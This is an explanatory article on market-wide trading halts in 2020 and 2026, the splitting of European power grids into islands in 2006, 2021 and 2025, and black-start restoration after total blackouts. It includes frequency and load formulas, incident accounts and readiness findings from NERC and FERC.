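Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening because the bad news came overnight. Connault found that a large fund tracking the S&P 500 was already down 7% at about 9:10 on 9 March. The index did not fall that far until 9:34 because it counts each share at the previous day's price until that share trades, and the New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand. On 16 March the halt began before most of the shares in the index had opened on their home exchange.

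The halt procedures worked well, considering that they had not been used since 1997. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Futures trading was slower to stop. CME's staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later, by which time traders had exchanged about 4,400 contracts.

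The MWCB Working Group examined the four days at the SEC's request. It compared them with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the other trading days in the turbulent period between 24 February and 1 May. It measured volatility mainly by how much the midpoint between the best bid and best ask moved each second. Volatility was unusually high on the four days, but soon after each reopening it dropped to about the level of the other turbulent days. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as a normal January opening. From this the group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

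The group also rejected the idea that the 7% and 13% thresholds have a magnet effect. It noted that the index fell no further than 6.07% on 11 March, and that after each halt prices settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. In 2016 some members of an SEC advisory committee had recommended moving the first threshold back to 10%, partly because of what happened in China. The one person who served on both bodies no longer thought the change was necessary.

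This is weak evidence against a magnet effect. The theory concerns how fast prices approach a threshold, and they can still settle elsewhere afterwards. On three of the four days, the halt came less than six minutes after the opening, so most of the approach happened overnight, when the rule doesn't apply. 18 March was the only day with a long approach during trading hours.

*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, summarises a second study of the same halts. The study used detailed records of trades and quotes for the smallest stocks in the S&P 500 and those just outside it. It found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts. Just before the halts, traders tended to avoid aggressive trading, which is evidence against a rush to sell. However, market makers became more reluctant to post orders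 after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single stock.

Both studies come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The federation is the exchanges' trade association, and the exchanges wrote the MWCB Working Group's report about their own rules. The group's advisers worked for BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four large trading firms. These people had the best data and knew the systems well, so their account of how the halts operated is probably reliable. Their judgement that the halts helped warrants more caution, because it supported keeping rules that their employers had designed or worked under.

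### The missing comparison

Even a disinterested researcher could not have compared March 2020 with the same days without halts, because the rule stops every US exchange at once and leaves no part of the market open for comparison. The exchanges halted both of the federation's groups of stocks, so comparing the groups can show whether belonging to the index matters but cannot show the effect of a halt.

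Comparing a market before and after a halt is biased towards finding that the halt helped, because halts start when conditions are extreme and extreme conditions usually ease. Time of day adds to this bias. Prices are normally most volatile just after the opening and settle during the morning, so volatility would probably have fallen anyway on three of the four days. Hui Chen, one of the magnet model's creators, told Vereckey that the data showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market neared the threshold and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts, though he has no comparison market either.

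Researchers can use computer simulations to estimate how a market would have behaved without a halt. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated traders reacting to a burst of mistaken orders. Halts and price limits worked about equally well when they had the same settings. However, the result depends on how the researchers programmed the traders, and most real crashes do not start with mistaken orders.

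A better method uses chance differences in timing in a real market, as *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) did with the length of the auctions that follow a suspension. If stocks with slightly longer auctions trade more smoothly afterwards, the extra time is a plausible cause. This can help an exchange decide how long a suspension should last, but not whether to suspend trading at all, because every stock in the comparison was suspended.

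### What people do with the time

Connault points out that a computer could run an auction in less than 15 minutes. Halts last that long so that people can learn what has happened and change their orders. He found some signs that they did so on 9 March 2020. Occasionally, many orders disappeared at once while nothing else in the market was happening, which suggests that someone had stepped in. He could not tell what those people had decided, or whether they would have decided the same with the market open.

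In March 2020, the help traders were waiting for took much longer to arrange than a 15-minute halt allowed. On 17 March the Federal Reserve announced a lending programme for short-term debt markets, the government signalled support for direct payments to households, and the S&P 500 rose 6%. Trading still halted again the next day.

South Korea has far more experience with market-wide halts than the United States, which has had them on five days since introducing them in 1988. On 6 November 2026, South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% within about three minutes of the opening, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes. According to the Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), this was the exchange's tenth such halt of the year.

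Nothing suggests that a faulty program caused the fall. US technology shares had dropped overnight because investors feared that the midterm election results would slow the building of AI data centres. The halt could not change that news, and selling pressure remained afterwards. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that at 9:34, shortly after trading resumed, the exchange also restricted selling by programs.

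Chen advises setting wider thresholds in markets that normally move more, and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. Ten halts in a year suggest that South Korea's threshold is too tight for its present market, although an exceptionally bad year could produce the same number. If the threshold is too tight, the exchange is repeatedly stopping investors from acting on real news.

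## Splitting a failing grid into islands

A trading halt protects a market by stopping all of it, but a grid has to keep running while its defences act. When the frequency falls, generators first raise their output. If it keeps falling, relays disconnect customers. If the generators in one area fall out of step with those in another, relays open the lines between them and the grid breaks into islands. Engineers have also designed ways to split the grid deliberately, at places that give each island a better chance of surviving.

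### How long the defences have

The frequency formula from the first section can also be written with the size of the island shown separately:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

Here $df/dt$ is the initial rate of change in hertz per second, $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is generation minus demand (negative in a shortage) and $S$ is the total capacity of the running generators. $H$, the inertia constant, is the energy in their spinning parts divided by $S$. *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021), from the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, defines $S$ to include the capacity of solar panels and other sources that connect through electronics. These add capacity but no spinning mass, so $H$ falls as their share grows.

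Suppose an island with 10 GW of generating capacity, running at 50 Hz, suddenly loses 1 GW of supply.

| | $H$ = 4 s | $H$ = 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fall in frequency | 0.625 Hz per second | 1.25 Hz per second |
| Time to reach 49 Hz, where load shedding starts | 1.6 s | 0.8 s |
| Frequency 0.2 s after that | 48.88 Hz | 48.75 Hz |
| Largest loss that keeps the fall within 1 Hz per second | 1.6 GW | 0.8 GW |

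The third row matters because a relay needs time to measure the frequency and a breaker needs time to open. The last row uses a limit of 1 Hz per second, which ENTSO-E (2021) considers critical because most existing protection is too slow for anything faster. With half the inertia, the same island can survive the sudden loss of only half as much power.

Grid inertia is falling. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) reports that Britain's spinning machines stored more than 300 gigawatt-seconds of energy in 2010, and that the operator now accepts as little as 120. A sudden 1 GW loss would have lowered the frequency by about 0.08 Hz per second in 2010, and could now lower it by 0.21 Hz per second. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives an $H$ of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for Spain and Portugal in the blackout of April 2025, when their lines to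 France disconnected.

### Reserves and load shedding

Some generators run below full power so that they can produce more when the frequency drops. They usually follow a rule called droop:

$$R = P_{max}\cdot\frac{100}{s}\cdot\frac{\Delta f}{f_0}$$

$R$ is the extra power, $P_{max}$ is the unit's capacity, $\Delta f$ is how far the frequency has fallen below the point where the response starts, and $s$ is the droop in percent. A smaller $s$ gives a stronger response. Some direct-current cables between grids follow the same rule. During the European split of January 2021, the frequency in Belgium fell about 0.15 Hz below the point where Nemo Link, a 1,000 MW cable from Britain, starts to respond. With a droop of 5%, the formula gives 60 MW of extra power, and ENTSO-E recorded 57 MW.

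Operators size these reserves for the loss of a large power station or two, but a split can cut off several times as much power. France and Italy therefore pay industrial customers to accept sudden disconnection. A remote signal opens the customers' breakers in about 0.2 seconds, before the frequency falls far enough to affect households.

Ordinary load shedding comes next. Relays in substations disconnect blocks of customers at successively lower frequencies. The relays act without a message from a control room, so they work even if communications fail. In Britain the first step is at 48.8 Hz. The frequency fell that far in August 2019, and about a million customers lost power.

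Load shedding is crude because each relay measures only the local frequency. If each step disconnects too little load, the frequency keeps falling, and if it disconnects too much, the frequency rises above normal. A relay that disconnects a neighbourhood also disconnects the solar panels there, so it may remove less net demand than the operator expected.

### How areas fall out of step

Load shedding corrects a shortage of power, but a grid can also split while its total generation matches demand. The power that flows from one area to another over a line depends on how far the first area's generators are ahead of the second's in their rotation:

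$$P = \frac{V_1 V_2}{X}\sin\delta$$

$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the voltages at the two ends, $X$ is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and $\delta$ is the angle between the two areas. The flow is greatest when $\delta$ is 90 degrees. Suppose two identical lines can together carry at most 8 GW and are carrying 5 GW. If one disconnects, the other can carry at most 4 GW. The 1 GW it can't carry speeds up the generators in the exporting area, which increases $\delta$. Once $\delta$ passes 90 degrees, the line carries less power as the angle grows, so the generators accelerate even more.

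As the areas slip out of step, the voltage on the lines between them collapses and the current surges. Distance relays detect short circuits by a low ratio of voltage to current, so they respond to this swing too and open the line. Some grids also have dedicated out-of-step relays, which distinguish a swing from a short circuit by how quickly the ratio changes. Opening the line limits the mechanical stress on the generators, but the grid splits wherever the swing trips a relay, so generation and demand may be badly balanced within the islands.

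### The splits of 2006 and 2021

On 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a pair of lines over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. The shipyard had asked for the switching to happen three hours earlier than planned, according to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, ENTSO-E's predecessor. E.ON Netz told its neighbours about the new time only that evening, and its staff relied on experience rather than calculating whether the grid could withstand another line failure.

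Power moved onto a line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf. E.ON Netz's relay at one end would open the line at 3,000 amperes, but its neighbour RWE had set the relay at the other end to 2,100, and E.ON's dispatchers did not take the lower limit into account. When the current came close to that limit, they connected two busbars, the conductors to which a substation's lines attach, expecting to reduce the current by 80 amperes. The change instead raised it by 67 amperes, according to later simulations, and the line opened. Fifteen seconds later the European grid had split into three parts.

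The split of 8 January 2021 also began with an overloaded connection. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), warm weather and the Orthodox Christmas holiday had reduced demand in the Balkans, while countries further north-west were cold and importing power. Much of this power passed through a breaker linking two busbars at Ernestinovo in Croatia. The Croatian operator's computer model represented the two busbars as one point, so its automatic security checks could not include a failure of the breaker. At 14:04:25 the breaker opened. Two transformers and a Serbian line overloaded, and within 20 seconds relays had disconnected lines from the Romanian border to the Adriatic.

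| | 4 November 2006 | 8 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance on each side | West: 8,940 MW short; north-east: over 10,000 MW surplus; south-east: about 770 MW short | North-west: 5,800 MW short; south-east: 5,800 MW surplus |
| Furthest frequency from 50 Hz | West: about 49 Hz; north-east: about 51.4 Hz; south-east: about 49.8 Hz | North-west: 49.74 Hz; south-east: 50.6 Hz |
| Customers cut off | More than 15 million households | About 1,700 MW of industry under contract and 300 MW of other demand |
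| Time to reconnect | 38 minutes | About an hour |

In 2006 relays and operators in the western island disconnected about 17,000 MW of customer demand and 1,600 MW of pumps, roughly twice the original shortage. They had to disconnect so much because the island lost another 10,900 MW of generation after the split. Much of this came from small wind farms and combined heat-and-power plants, which local network rules generally required to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. Load shedding for the whole island starts at about 49 Hz, so these plants disconnected before it began.

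European rules now require new generators to stay connected between 49 and 51 Hz, but older plants may follow national rules. In 2021, wrong settings still disconnected 620 MW of generation in the north-western island, far from the split. A cable link between France and Spain also shut down because some of its auxiliary equipment was set to disconnect at 49.75 Hz and the frequency fell to 49.74 Hz.

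### Surviving as an island

An island first has to balance generation and demand, which is easier if the two were nearly balanced before the split. In 2006 the western island had a shortfall of about 5% of its generation, and load shedding kept it from collapsing. The part of the Czech grid that separated on 4 July 2025 was far more unbalanced.

ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) traces that failure to a broken conductor on a major line and then the loss of a power-station unit after a stuck valve shut down its boiler. With the remaining connections overloaded, an operator switched off one line at 11:59:44. Three seconds later, relays opened the last two connections. The new island, whose customers had been using roughly 2,300 MW, had a shortfall of about 1,800 MW and collapsed within 0.78 seconds.

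The frequency fell at up to 3.5 Hz per second. At that rate it would take less than 0.3 seconds to reach 49 Hz and about 0.7 seconds to reach 47.5 Hz, the lower end of the range in which European generators must stay connected. ENTSO-E's final findings, *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), confirm that load shedding could not prevent the collapse. About a million homes and other supply points, including some in Prague, lost power, according to OSW's *Czech Republic without power* (2025). Three power-station units stayed running by supplying only their own equipment, and operators reconnected them within two hours. The surrounding grid was still live, so all the lost demand was back by 17:35.

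A surplus of power can also endanger an island. In north-eastern Europe in 2006, about 6,200 MW of wind generation disconnected as the frequency rose, which reduced the surplus. The wind farms then reconnected automatically while the island still had too much power. Polish and Czech operators compensated by reducing output at their own stations, so more power flowed east from Germany and loaded one Czech line to 140% of its limit. UCTE considered a further split a real danger. In 2021, Greece and Turkey each lost more than 1,000 MW of generation, although their island had a surplus. Both went from exporting power to importing it, and they came close to separating from the rest of the island.

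An island also needs its own voltage control, because reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances. The power stations that supplied reactive power before the split may now be outside the island. Load shedding can make voltage harder to control, since lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

Droop shares the load among generators, but in a shortage it leaves the frequency below 50 Hz. In a small island, one generator then brings the frequency back to 50 Hz while the others stay on droop. If two generators were both set to hold exactly 50 Hz, a tiny difference between their measurements could drive one to full power and the other to its minimum.

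In a large island, the operators are supposed to choose a frequency leader. In 2021 the Romanian operator should have led the south-eastern island but was too busy with line outages in its own network, so the Serbian operator EMS took over. EMS was too small to control the frequency alone, so it telephoned other operators to ask them to reduce output. This succeeded, but it depended on working telephones and on staff who knew whom to call.

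### Choosing where and when to cut

Unplanned splits tend to happen along the lines carrying the most power, because those are the most likely to overload, so the islands lose a large flow just as they separate. Planned islanding would cut the grid elsewhere, but engineers disagree about what the best cut should minimise.

One way to choose where to cut is to minimise the imbalance, the difference between generation and demand in each island. Another is to minimise the disruption, the total flow on the cut lines, regardless of direction. Suppose one cut crosses a line carrying 500 MW east and another carrying 450 MW west. It leaves an imbalance of only 50 MW but disrupts 950 MW. A second cut crosses a single line carrying 200 MW, so both figures are 200 MW. The first cut requires less load shedding, but the 950 MW has to take new routes inside the islands, where it may overload other lines.

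*Online Coherence Identification Using Dynamic Time Warping for Controlled Islanding* (2017) and *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks* (2020) both minimise disruption and require each island's generators to swing together, since generators that swing against each other could split the island again. *Controlled Islanding via Weak Submodularity* (2018) instead trades off imbalance against how well the generators swing together. Its tests used simulated networks with 39 and 118 nodes, far smaller than the European grid.

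Timing the split is at least as difficult. In one simulation in the 2017 paper, two failures occurred two seconds apart and the grid became unstable 4.45 seconds after the second. In that time, a computer would have to measure how the generators were moving, choose which lines to open and open them. Acting too early may cut off customers on a grid that would have recovered, but if the computer waits until it is certain, relays may already have split the grid elsewhere. It also needs correct data about the network, and in both 2006 and 2021 the operators lacked accurate information about the connection that failed.

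A simpler approach is to prepare for the splits that seem most likely. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023) calculated the initial rate of frequency change for many ways of dividing continental Europe in two. *The Benefits of an Integrated Approach for Stability-Constrained Power System Planning* (2026) includes a limit on this rate in a model for deciding what new equipment to install, and assumes that the imbalance after a split equals the flow between the two areas before it. In the 10 GW island above, if $H$ is 2 seconds, the operator could limit imports to 0.8 GW or pay for enough inertia to import 1.6 GW safely. Limiting imports makes electricity more expensive every day but helps only in a rare split. In *Project Inertia Phase II* (2025), ENTSO-E favours keeping inertia above a minimum.

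### Microgrids and grid-forming inverters

A microgrid is a small network, serving a hospital campus or a village, for example, that can disconnect from the main grid and run on its own generation. It usually depends on solar panels and batteries, which connect through inverters that turn direct current into alternating current. Most inverters are grid-following, meaning they measure the existing voltage and feed in current in time with it. If the main grid's voltage is lost, they shut down, so a microgrid can lose power even when its panels are in full sun.

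A grid-forming inverter creates the voltage and frequency itself, so other inverters can follow it. In an island with no spinning generators, $H$ is zero and the frequency formula no longer applies. The inverter's software sets how the frequency responds, and a battery can supply power almost at once. But the inverter can deliver only slightly more than its rated current, whereas a spinning generator can briefly deliver several times its own. Relays that detect short circuits by a large surge of current may miss one in a microgrid, so engineers have to change the relays' settings or use a different kind.

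European rules are starting to require this capability. In November 2025, ENTSO-E (2025) published detailed technical proposals for grid-forming generators and batteries to support a draft revision of the European connection rules. Planners may already be relying on it. *The Benefits of an Integrated Approach for Stability-Constrained Power System Planning* assumes that some grid-forming source is always running at each point in its model. This is plausible when a point represents a whole region, but a single town could easily have no such source running.

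Stored energy limits how long a microgrid can last. If a hospital needs 2 MW and has a full 8 MWh battery, the battery alone lasts four hours. With solar panels supplying an average of 1 MW, it lasts eight hours, provided the sun shines throughout. To get through a long outage, the hospital would have to disconnect less important equipment or add a generator and fuel.

### Joining islands again

Operators usually reconnect islands as soon as they can, although they might keep them apart after a cyberattack. Before a breaker closes to join two islands, both sides must have nearly the same voltage and frequency and be at nearly the same point in the alternating-current cycle. The phase angle between them changes by 360 degrees a second for each hertz of difference in frequency. At a difference of 0.3 Hz, the angle stays within 10 degrees of a match for less than 0.2 seconds at a time, compared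 with more than half a second at 0.1 Hz.

A line closed at the right moment can still fail to reconnect two islands, because it has to pull two huge sets of generators into step. In 2006 German operators made seven failed attempts to join the western and north-eastern islands. Lines closed and opened again within seconds, usually when the frequencies differed by about 0.3 Hz. The seventh attempt failed at a difference of about 0.15 Hz, but the eighth succeeded at 0.18 Hz. UCTE notes that the eighth used a much shorter line, closer to generation in the west. A shorter line has lower reactance, so by the power-flow formula it can pull the two sides together more strongly. Operators then closed 12 more lines within six minutes.

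Before reconnecting the grid in 2021, the operators in the Balkans agreed to wait until the frequencies were within 0.1 Hz of each other and then close three strong connections in quick succession. They began at 15:07:25 at Ernestinovo, where the split had started, and closed the third connection just over two minutes later. Dispatchers in Croatia and Serbia kept a telephone line open throughout.

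ENTSO-E judged that operators handled the 2021 split better than the one in 2006, partly because of a shared warning system introduced after 2006. Reconnection took longer in 2021, but this was because operators waited for safer conditions while almost all customers still had power. The 2021 split also interrupted a much smaller flow of power, so the better outcome was not due to procedures alone. In July 2021 Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of Europe for about an hour, and some customers lost power again. The *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), by the EU energy regulators' agency ACER, stressed the need to stop small generators from disconnecting, the same weakness that had doubled the load shedding in 2006.

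## Restarting a grid after a total blackout

When a blackout leaves no live grid to draw on, operators need a black start, which means restarting power stations without outside power. Black-start planning grew out of the blackout of November 1965, when a cascading failure cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, some of them for up to 13 hours. Utilities had given black starts little thought before then, and *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor et al., 2019) reports that they were the main difficulty for many utilities during the blackout.

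### From the first generator to the last customer

Operators first find out which areas have no power and what equipment is damaged. After a cascade they may not know which breakers are open, so energising a line too early could feed a short circuit or connect a whole city to one small generator. They also check fuel supplies, telephones and roads. If SCADA has failed, people at the substations read the gauges and relay the figures to the control room.

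Next, crews start a black-start unit. At a hydroelectric station, a small diesel generator can power the controls and pumps. The crew let water into the turbine, bring the main generator up to speed and then to voltage, and close the breaker that connects it to a transmission line. The main generator then has to hold the frequency steady by itself, which is unfamiliar work at some stations. One grid company complained about this unfamiliarity in FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a study by the US energy regulator and the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards. The company also said that nobody had a verified list of the Texas generators that could control frequency alone.

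The unit then energises the cranking path, which consists of the lines and substations that lead to the next power station. Operators disconnect everything else from the path beforehand so that the small unit doesn't have to supply it. When power reaches the next station, its crew can run the pumps and fans and start the generators.

Generators need some load to run steadily, so operators reconnect customers during the restart. They prioritise those that help the restart, such as gas compressors and control centres, followed by places such as hospitals and waterworks, and reconnect most homes later.

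Nuclear stations also need power early, because their fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down and the cooling pumps must run. Diesel generators on site can power the pumps, but US stations also need a designated outside source in case the generators fail. The island therefore sends scarce power to stations that cannot supply any in return for some time. Gracia and colleagues estimate that restarting a nuclear station takes several days, and US safety rules discourage restarting while the grid might fail again.

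On a large grid, crews build several islands at once and then join them. PJM runs the grid in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Under its restoration manual (PJM, 2026), it has to approve each connection before the local grid company adjusts the smaller island's frequency to match the larger one's. Operators then close more lines between the islands, reconnect the remaining customers and return the generators to automatic control.

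Until an island is connected to the rest of the grid, a disturbance that a normal grid would absorb can shut down the island's generators. The crew then have to start again, as happened in Spain in April 2025.

### Voltage rise and transformer inrush

Energising an empty line can raise its voltage to a dangerous level. A high-voltage line produces reactive power because its wires and the ground beneath them act like the plates of a capacitor. When the line carries a heavy current, the magnetic field around the wires absorbs much of this reactive power. An empty line carries almost no current, so its magnetic field absorbs little reactive power and the voltage rises.

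PJM's largest lines, which run at 500 or 765 kilovolts, produce about 1.7 megavars (MVAR, the unit of reactive power) per mile, according to its manual. A 70-mile line therefore produces about 119 MVAR. Generators can absorb some of this, but a small black-start unit may not absorb enough. Operators therefore connect enough generation and load before energising a long line, and they can lower the voltage in advance. In one exercise in PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), a training guide for operators, the crew sets a transformer so that its 500-kilovolt side is at only 475 kilovolts before energising 20 miles of line.

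Transformers cause a different problem because reconnecting one can produce a surge of current, called inrush, that is hard to predict and can overwhelm a small generator. A transformer's iron core can keep 50 to 90% of its maximum working magnetism after the power goes off. If a crew reconnects the transformer at the wrong moment in the alternating-current cycle, the new magnetism adds to the old and saturates the core. The transformer then draws several times its rated current.

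One company found in a test that its 13-kilovolt generator could not energise a large transformer on its cranking path, according to FERC's 2018 review of nine companies' black-start preparations. The company solved the problem by lowering the generator's voltage to about 4 kilovolts, which kept the inrush current within limits.

During the South Australian blackout of September 2016, the black-start unit started, but the breaker connecting it to the next power station tripped and operators could not close it again. In earlier tests, staff had closed the breakers before starting the generator, so the voltage on the next station's transformers rose gradually. During the blackout, they used the same equipment in an untested sequence, bringing the generator up to full voltage before connecting the transformers, which caused a large inrush of current.

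### How much load an island can take

Each block of customers lowers the frequency when it is reconnected. A common rule limits a block to 5% of the generating capacity already running. PJM's training guide gives the example of an island with 1,500 MW running, 1,200 MW of load and a frequency of 59.9 Hz. The largest block is

$$0.05 \times 1{,}500 = 75 \text{ MW}$$

The generators have a droop of 5%, so by the droop formula in the previous section the frequency settles lower by

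$$\Delta f = 0.05 \times 60 \times \frac{75}{1{,}500} = 0.15 \text{ Hz}$$

The island ends up at 59.75 Hz, the bottom of the 59.75 to 61.0 Hz range that PJM allows during a restoration. The frequency will also dip briefly below that level because the generators take time to respond. It would be safer to raise the frequency to at least 60 Hz first, which would leave the island at 59.85 Hz or higher. The island has only 300 MW of unused capacity, so four such blocks would leave nothing in reserve to cover the loss of a generator.

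The 75 MW limit applies to what customers draw when the power returns, which can be far more than they normally use. Heaters and refrigerators usually switch on and off at different times, but after a long outage they all run at once. Motors also draw a surge of current as they start. Gracia and colleagues put demand at up to ten times the normal level for two to four seconds, then up to twice normal, falling back to normal after about 30 minutes.

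If demand doubles, the operators in PJM's example should reconnect customers who normally use only 37.5 MW. Reconnecting customers who normally use 75 MW would require the island to supply 150 MW, and the frequency would settle at 59.6 Hz. The initial surge could require even smaller blocks, so field crews may divide a neighbourhood's supply into sections and reconnect them one at a time. Some companies in the Texas study doubted that their training simulator reproduced this demand realistically, especially in extreme cold.

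The 5% rule slows the start of a restoration. The station sizes in the following example are invented, but the start-up needs are based on typical percentages from Gracia and colleagues: 0.5 to 1% of capacity for hydro, 1.5 to 2% for gas turbines and 7 to 8% for coal.

| Station started | Its capacity | Power needed to start it | Total running afterwards | Largest block afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
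| Hydro, with its own diesel generator | 200 MW | 1–2 MW | 200 MW | 10 MW |
| Gas turbines | 400 MW | 6–8 MW | 600 MW | 30 MW |
| Coal | 600 MW | 42–48 MW | 1,200 MW | 60 MW |

With only the hydro station running, a 10 MW block covers about 4,000 homes, if each normally uses 1.25 kW and demand doubles. The same 10 MW could start the gas turbines, which would triple the size of the next block, so operators have good reason to start the turbines first. The coal station needs more than the 30 MW limit, so its crew would have to start the pumps and fans in stages, then wait many hours for the boilers to produce enough steam.

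### What each starting source depends on

| Source | What it needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hydro | Water in the reservoir and a little power for controls | Severe drought, or an empty upper reservoir at a pumped-storage station |
| Gas turbine | Gas at sufficient pressure, or oil on site | Loss of gas supply, or frozen equipment |
| Diesel generator | Fuel in the tank, and later deliveries | An empty tank, or fuel that has thickened in the cold |
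| Battery | Enough charge and a grid-forming inverter | A battery that is empty or too small |
| Interconnector | A neighbouring grid with power to spare | A blackout or shortage on both sides |

Hydro is usually the most dependable black-start source because it needs little power to start, starts in under an hour and has its energy stored behind the dam. In 2019 it made up about 40% of US black-start units but only about 10% of US generating capacity. But flat regions have few suitable sites, and a hydro station far from the next power station needs a long cranking path, which brings the voltage and inrush problems described above.

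Most diesel generators are too small to restart much of a grid, but they can provide the initial power for a hydro station or gas turbine. If a diesel generator fails, the much larger station it was meant to start stays off.

Gracia and colleagues left batteries out of their list of practical sources, a judgement that was already becoming dated. A California utility had installed a 33 MW battery in 2016, partly to start a nearby gas-fired station, and demonstrated its emergency black-start capability the following year. The battery stores 20 MWh, enough for 36 minutes at full power, or five hours if the station needed 4 MW to start. But a battery used to trade electricity may be nearly empty when a blackout begins, unless its owner always keeps some charge in reserve.

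An interconnector could be faster than any of these because the neighbour's generators are already running. One Texas generator can draw its starting power from a neighbouring grid and then switch back to the Texas grid. PJM nevertheless plans to restart without outside help, a lesson it took from the 2003 blackout. This seems sensible, since whatever causes a blackout may also leave the neighbour short of power.

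### How gas supply and the grid depend on each other

Gas-fired stations usually burn gas as it arrives by pipeline. Gas wells, processing plants and some pipeline compressors need electricity. In Texas, production and processing rely mainly on the grid, and only a limited number of sites have backup power. A blackout could therefore cut off the fuel that gas-fired black-start units need to restart the grid.

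How soon this would happen is disputed. In NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), several companies expected gas to remain available during the early stages of a restoration. They have some grounds for this, since a blackout stops many customers from using gas, which leaves more in the pipelines, and many compressors burn gas from the pipeline itself. One pipeline company uses gas-driven compressors with backup generators at 97% of its main-line stations, and the stations' batteries last up to 36 hours. But other compressors need grid power, and extreme cold can freeze the wells. NERC neither carried out nor found any analysis to support the companies' expectation. Gas already in the pipelines may well last for the first few hours, but relying on it through several days of extreme cold would be much riskier.

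A contract for guaranteed gas supply and transport reduces the risk of losing gas to other customers. Of the 79 companies that answered NERC's question about contracts, 42% lacked a guarantee for supply, transport or both. Even with a guarantee, gas may not arrive if the computers that schedule deliveries are down or the supplier invokes a clause that excuses it in an emergency.

The rules for sharing gas in a shortage can also delay a restart. Since 2022, Texas has given homes priority over power stations for gas, with no exception for black-start units. This is reasonable in an ordinary shortage, but in a blackout many home heating systems lack the electricity to run, and sending gas to a black-start unit might get the heating working sooner.

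About half the units that NERC surveyed can burn a second fuel, usually oil. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, planned to require, starting in 2024, enough oil on site to run for 72 hours at full output. One company in the Texas study said that refilling its tanks took 7 to 20 days, so a station running at full output could use up its oil in three days and then wait a week or more for a refill. The oil would last longer at the low output typical of the first hours of a restoration. At least one Texas unit needs less than five minutes of gas to start before it can switch to oil, so it cannot use its oil if it has no gas.

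### Readiness in the winter storms of 2021 and 2022

Black-start units are most likely to fail in the same weather that makes a blackout more likely. During the storm of December 2022, more than 150 US units designated for black start had outages. They had a total capacity of about 19,000 MW, and 119 of them burned gas. At the worst point, about 18% of the generating capacity in the US part of the eastern grid was unavailable, and operators disconnected more than 5,400 MW of customer demand to keep the grid running. That was the largest deliberate disconnection in the eastern grid's history.

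The grid survived, so it is unknown whether the remaining black-start units could have restarted it. The 19,000 MW may not all have been unavailable at once, because the storm lasted six days and some units may have returned quickly. Even so, the number of failures suggests that operators cannot treat the loss of several black-start units as unrelated accidents.

The storm of February 2021 had already exposed similar weaknesses in Texas. One company in the study by FERC and NERC recorded about 100 problems at its black-start unit during the storm. Another company's list of customers claiming priority for electricity grew from about 200 to more than 2,000 afterwards. So many gas sites now count as priorities that crews would struggle to tell which ones a black-start unit depends on.

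ERCOT told the study team that its simulations showed it had enough black-start units. The simulations assumed that gas would keep flowing throughout the blackout. Most of those units burned gas, so the simulations left out the failure that most threatened the plan. The study recommended that the gas and electricity industries write a joint restoration plan, that operators include stored gas in their plans, and that Texas consider giving black-start units priority for gas.

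NERC repeated these recommendations for the rest of the country in 2025 and added nine of its own. It recommends that companies check black-start units before each winter, identify parts that could freeze (including those used only in a restart) and add cold-weather steps to their starting procedures. It also recommends minimum stocks of backup fuel. Only three of the 11 regional coordinators it surveyed had such a minimum, and they required enough fuel to run for 12 to 16 hours. Other recommendations cover joint planning with gas companies, communication with fuel suppliers, tests of units running on their second fuel, pollution waivers that officials can grant during a blackout, and simulator training for extreme cold.

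Some of these requests would be expensive to meet. RTO Insider's *Manual 36*, a digest of news about PJM, reports that a 2023 tender for black-start units with secure fuel found none for some parts of PJM's territory.

NERC's survey found two other problems that would affect even a unit that started perfectly. Most substation batteries are sized to last eight hours, so some breakers on the cranking path could lose their control power before crews reached them. Some companies have portable generators for this. Communication with fuel suppliers is also weak, because stations mostly use landlines and email, and only one reported a satellite backup with its main supplier. PJM assumes in its procedures that telecommunications are working normally, although it tells operators in its manual to learn the alternative routes.

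### What a passed test leaves unproved

NERC's standard requires grid companies to have a restoration plan that names the black-start units, the cranking paths and the stations to start next. They must check the plan at least every five years, but a simulation is enough. Each black-start unit must pass a test at least every three years in which it starts while disconnected from the grid and energises a busbar. This proves that the unit can start, but the test does not include energising the long lines and large transformers that cause much of the difficulty.

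Texas requires more:

| Test in Texas | How often | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Start without power from the Texas grid | Every year | Whether the unit can energise a transmission line |
| Energise a line | Every three years | Whether it stays stable when customers draw power |
| Supply a load | Every three years | Whether it can start another station's motors |
| Start the largest motor at the next station | Every five years | Whether the whole plan works in a real blackout |

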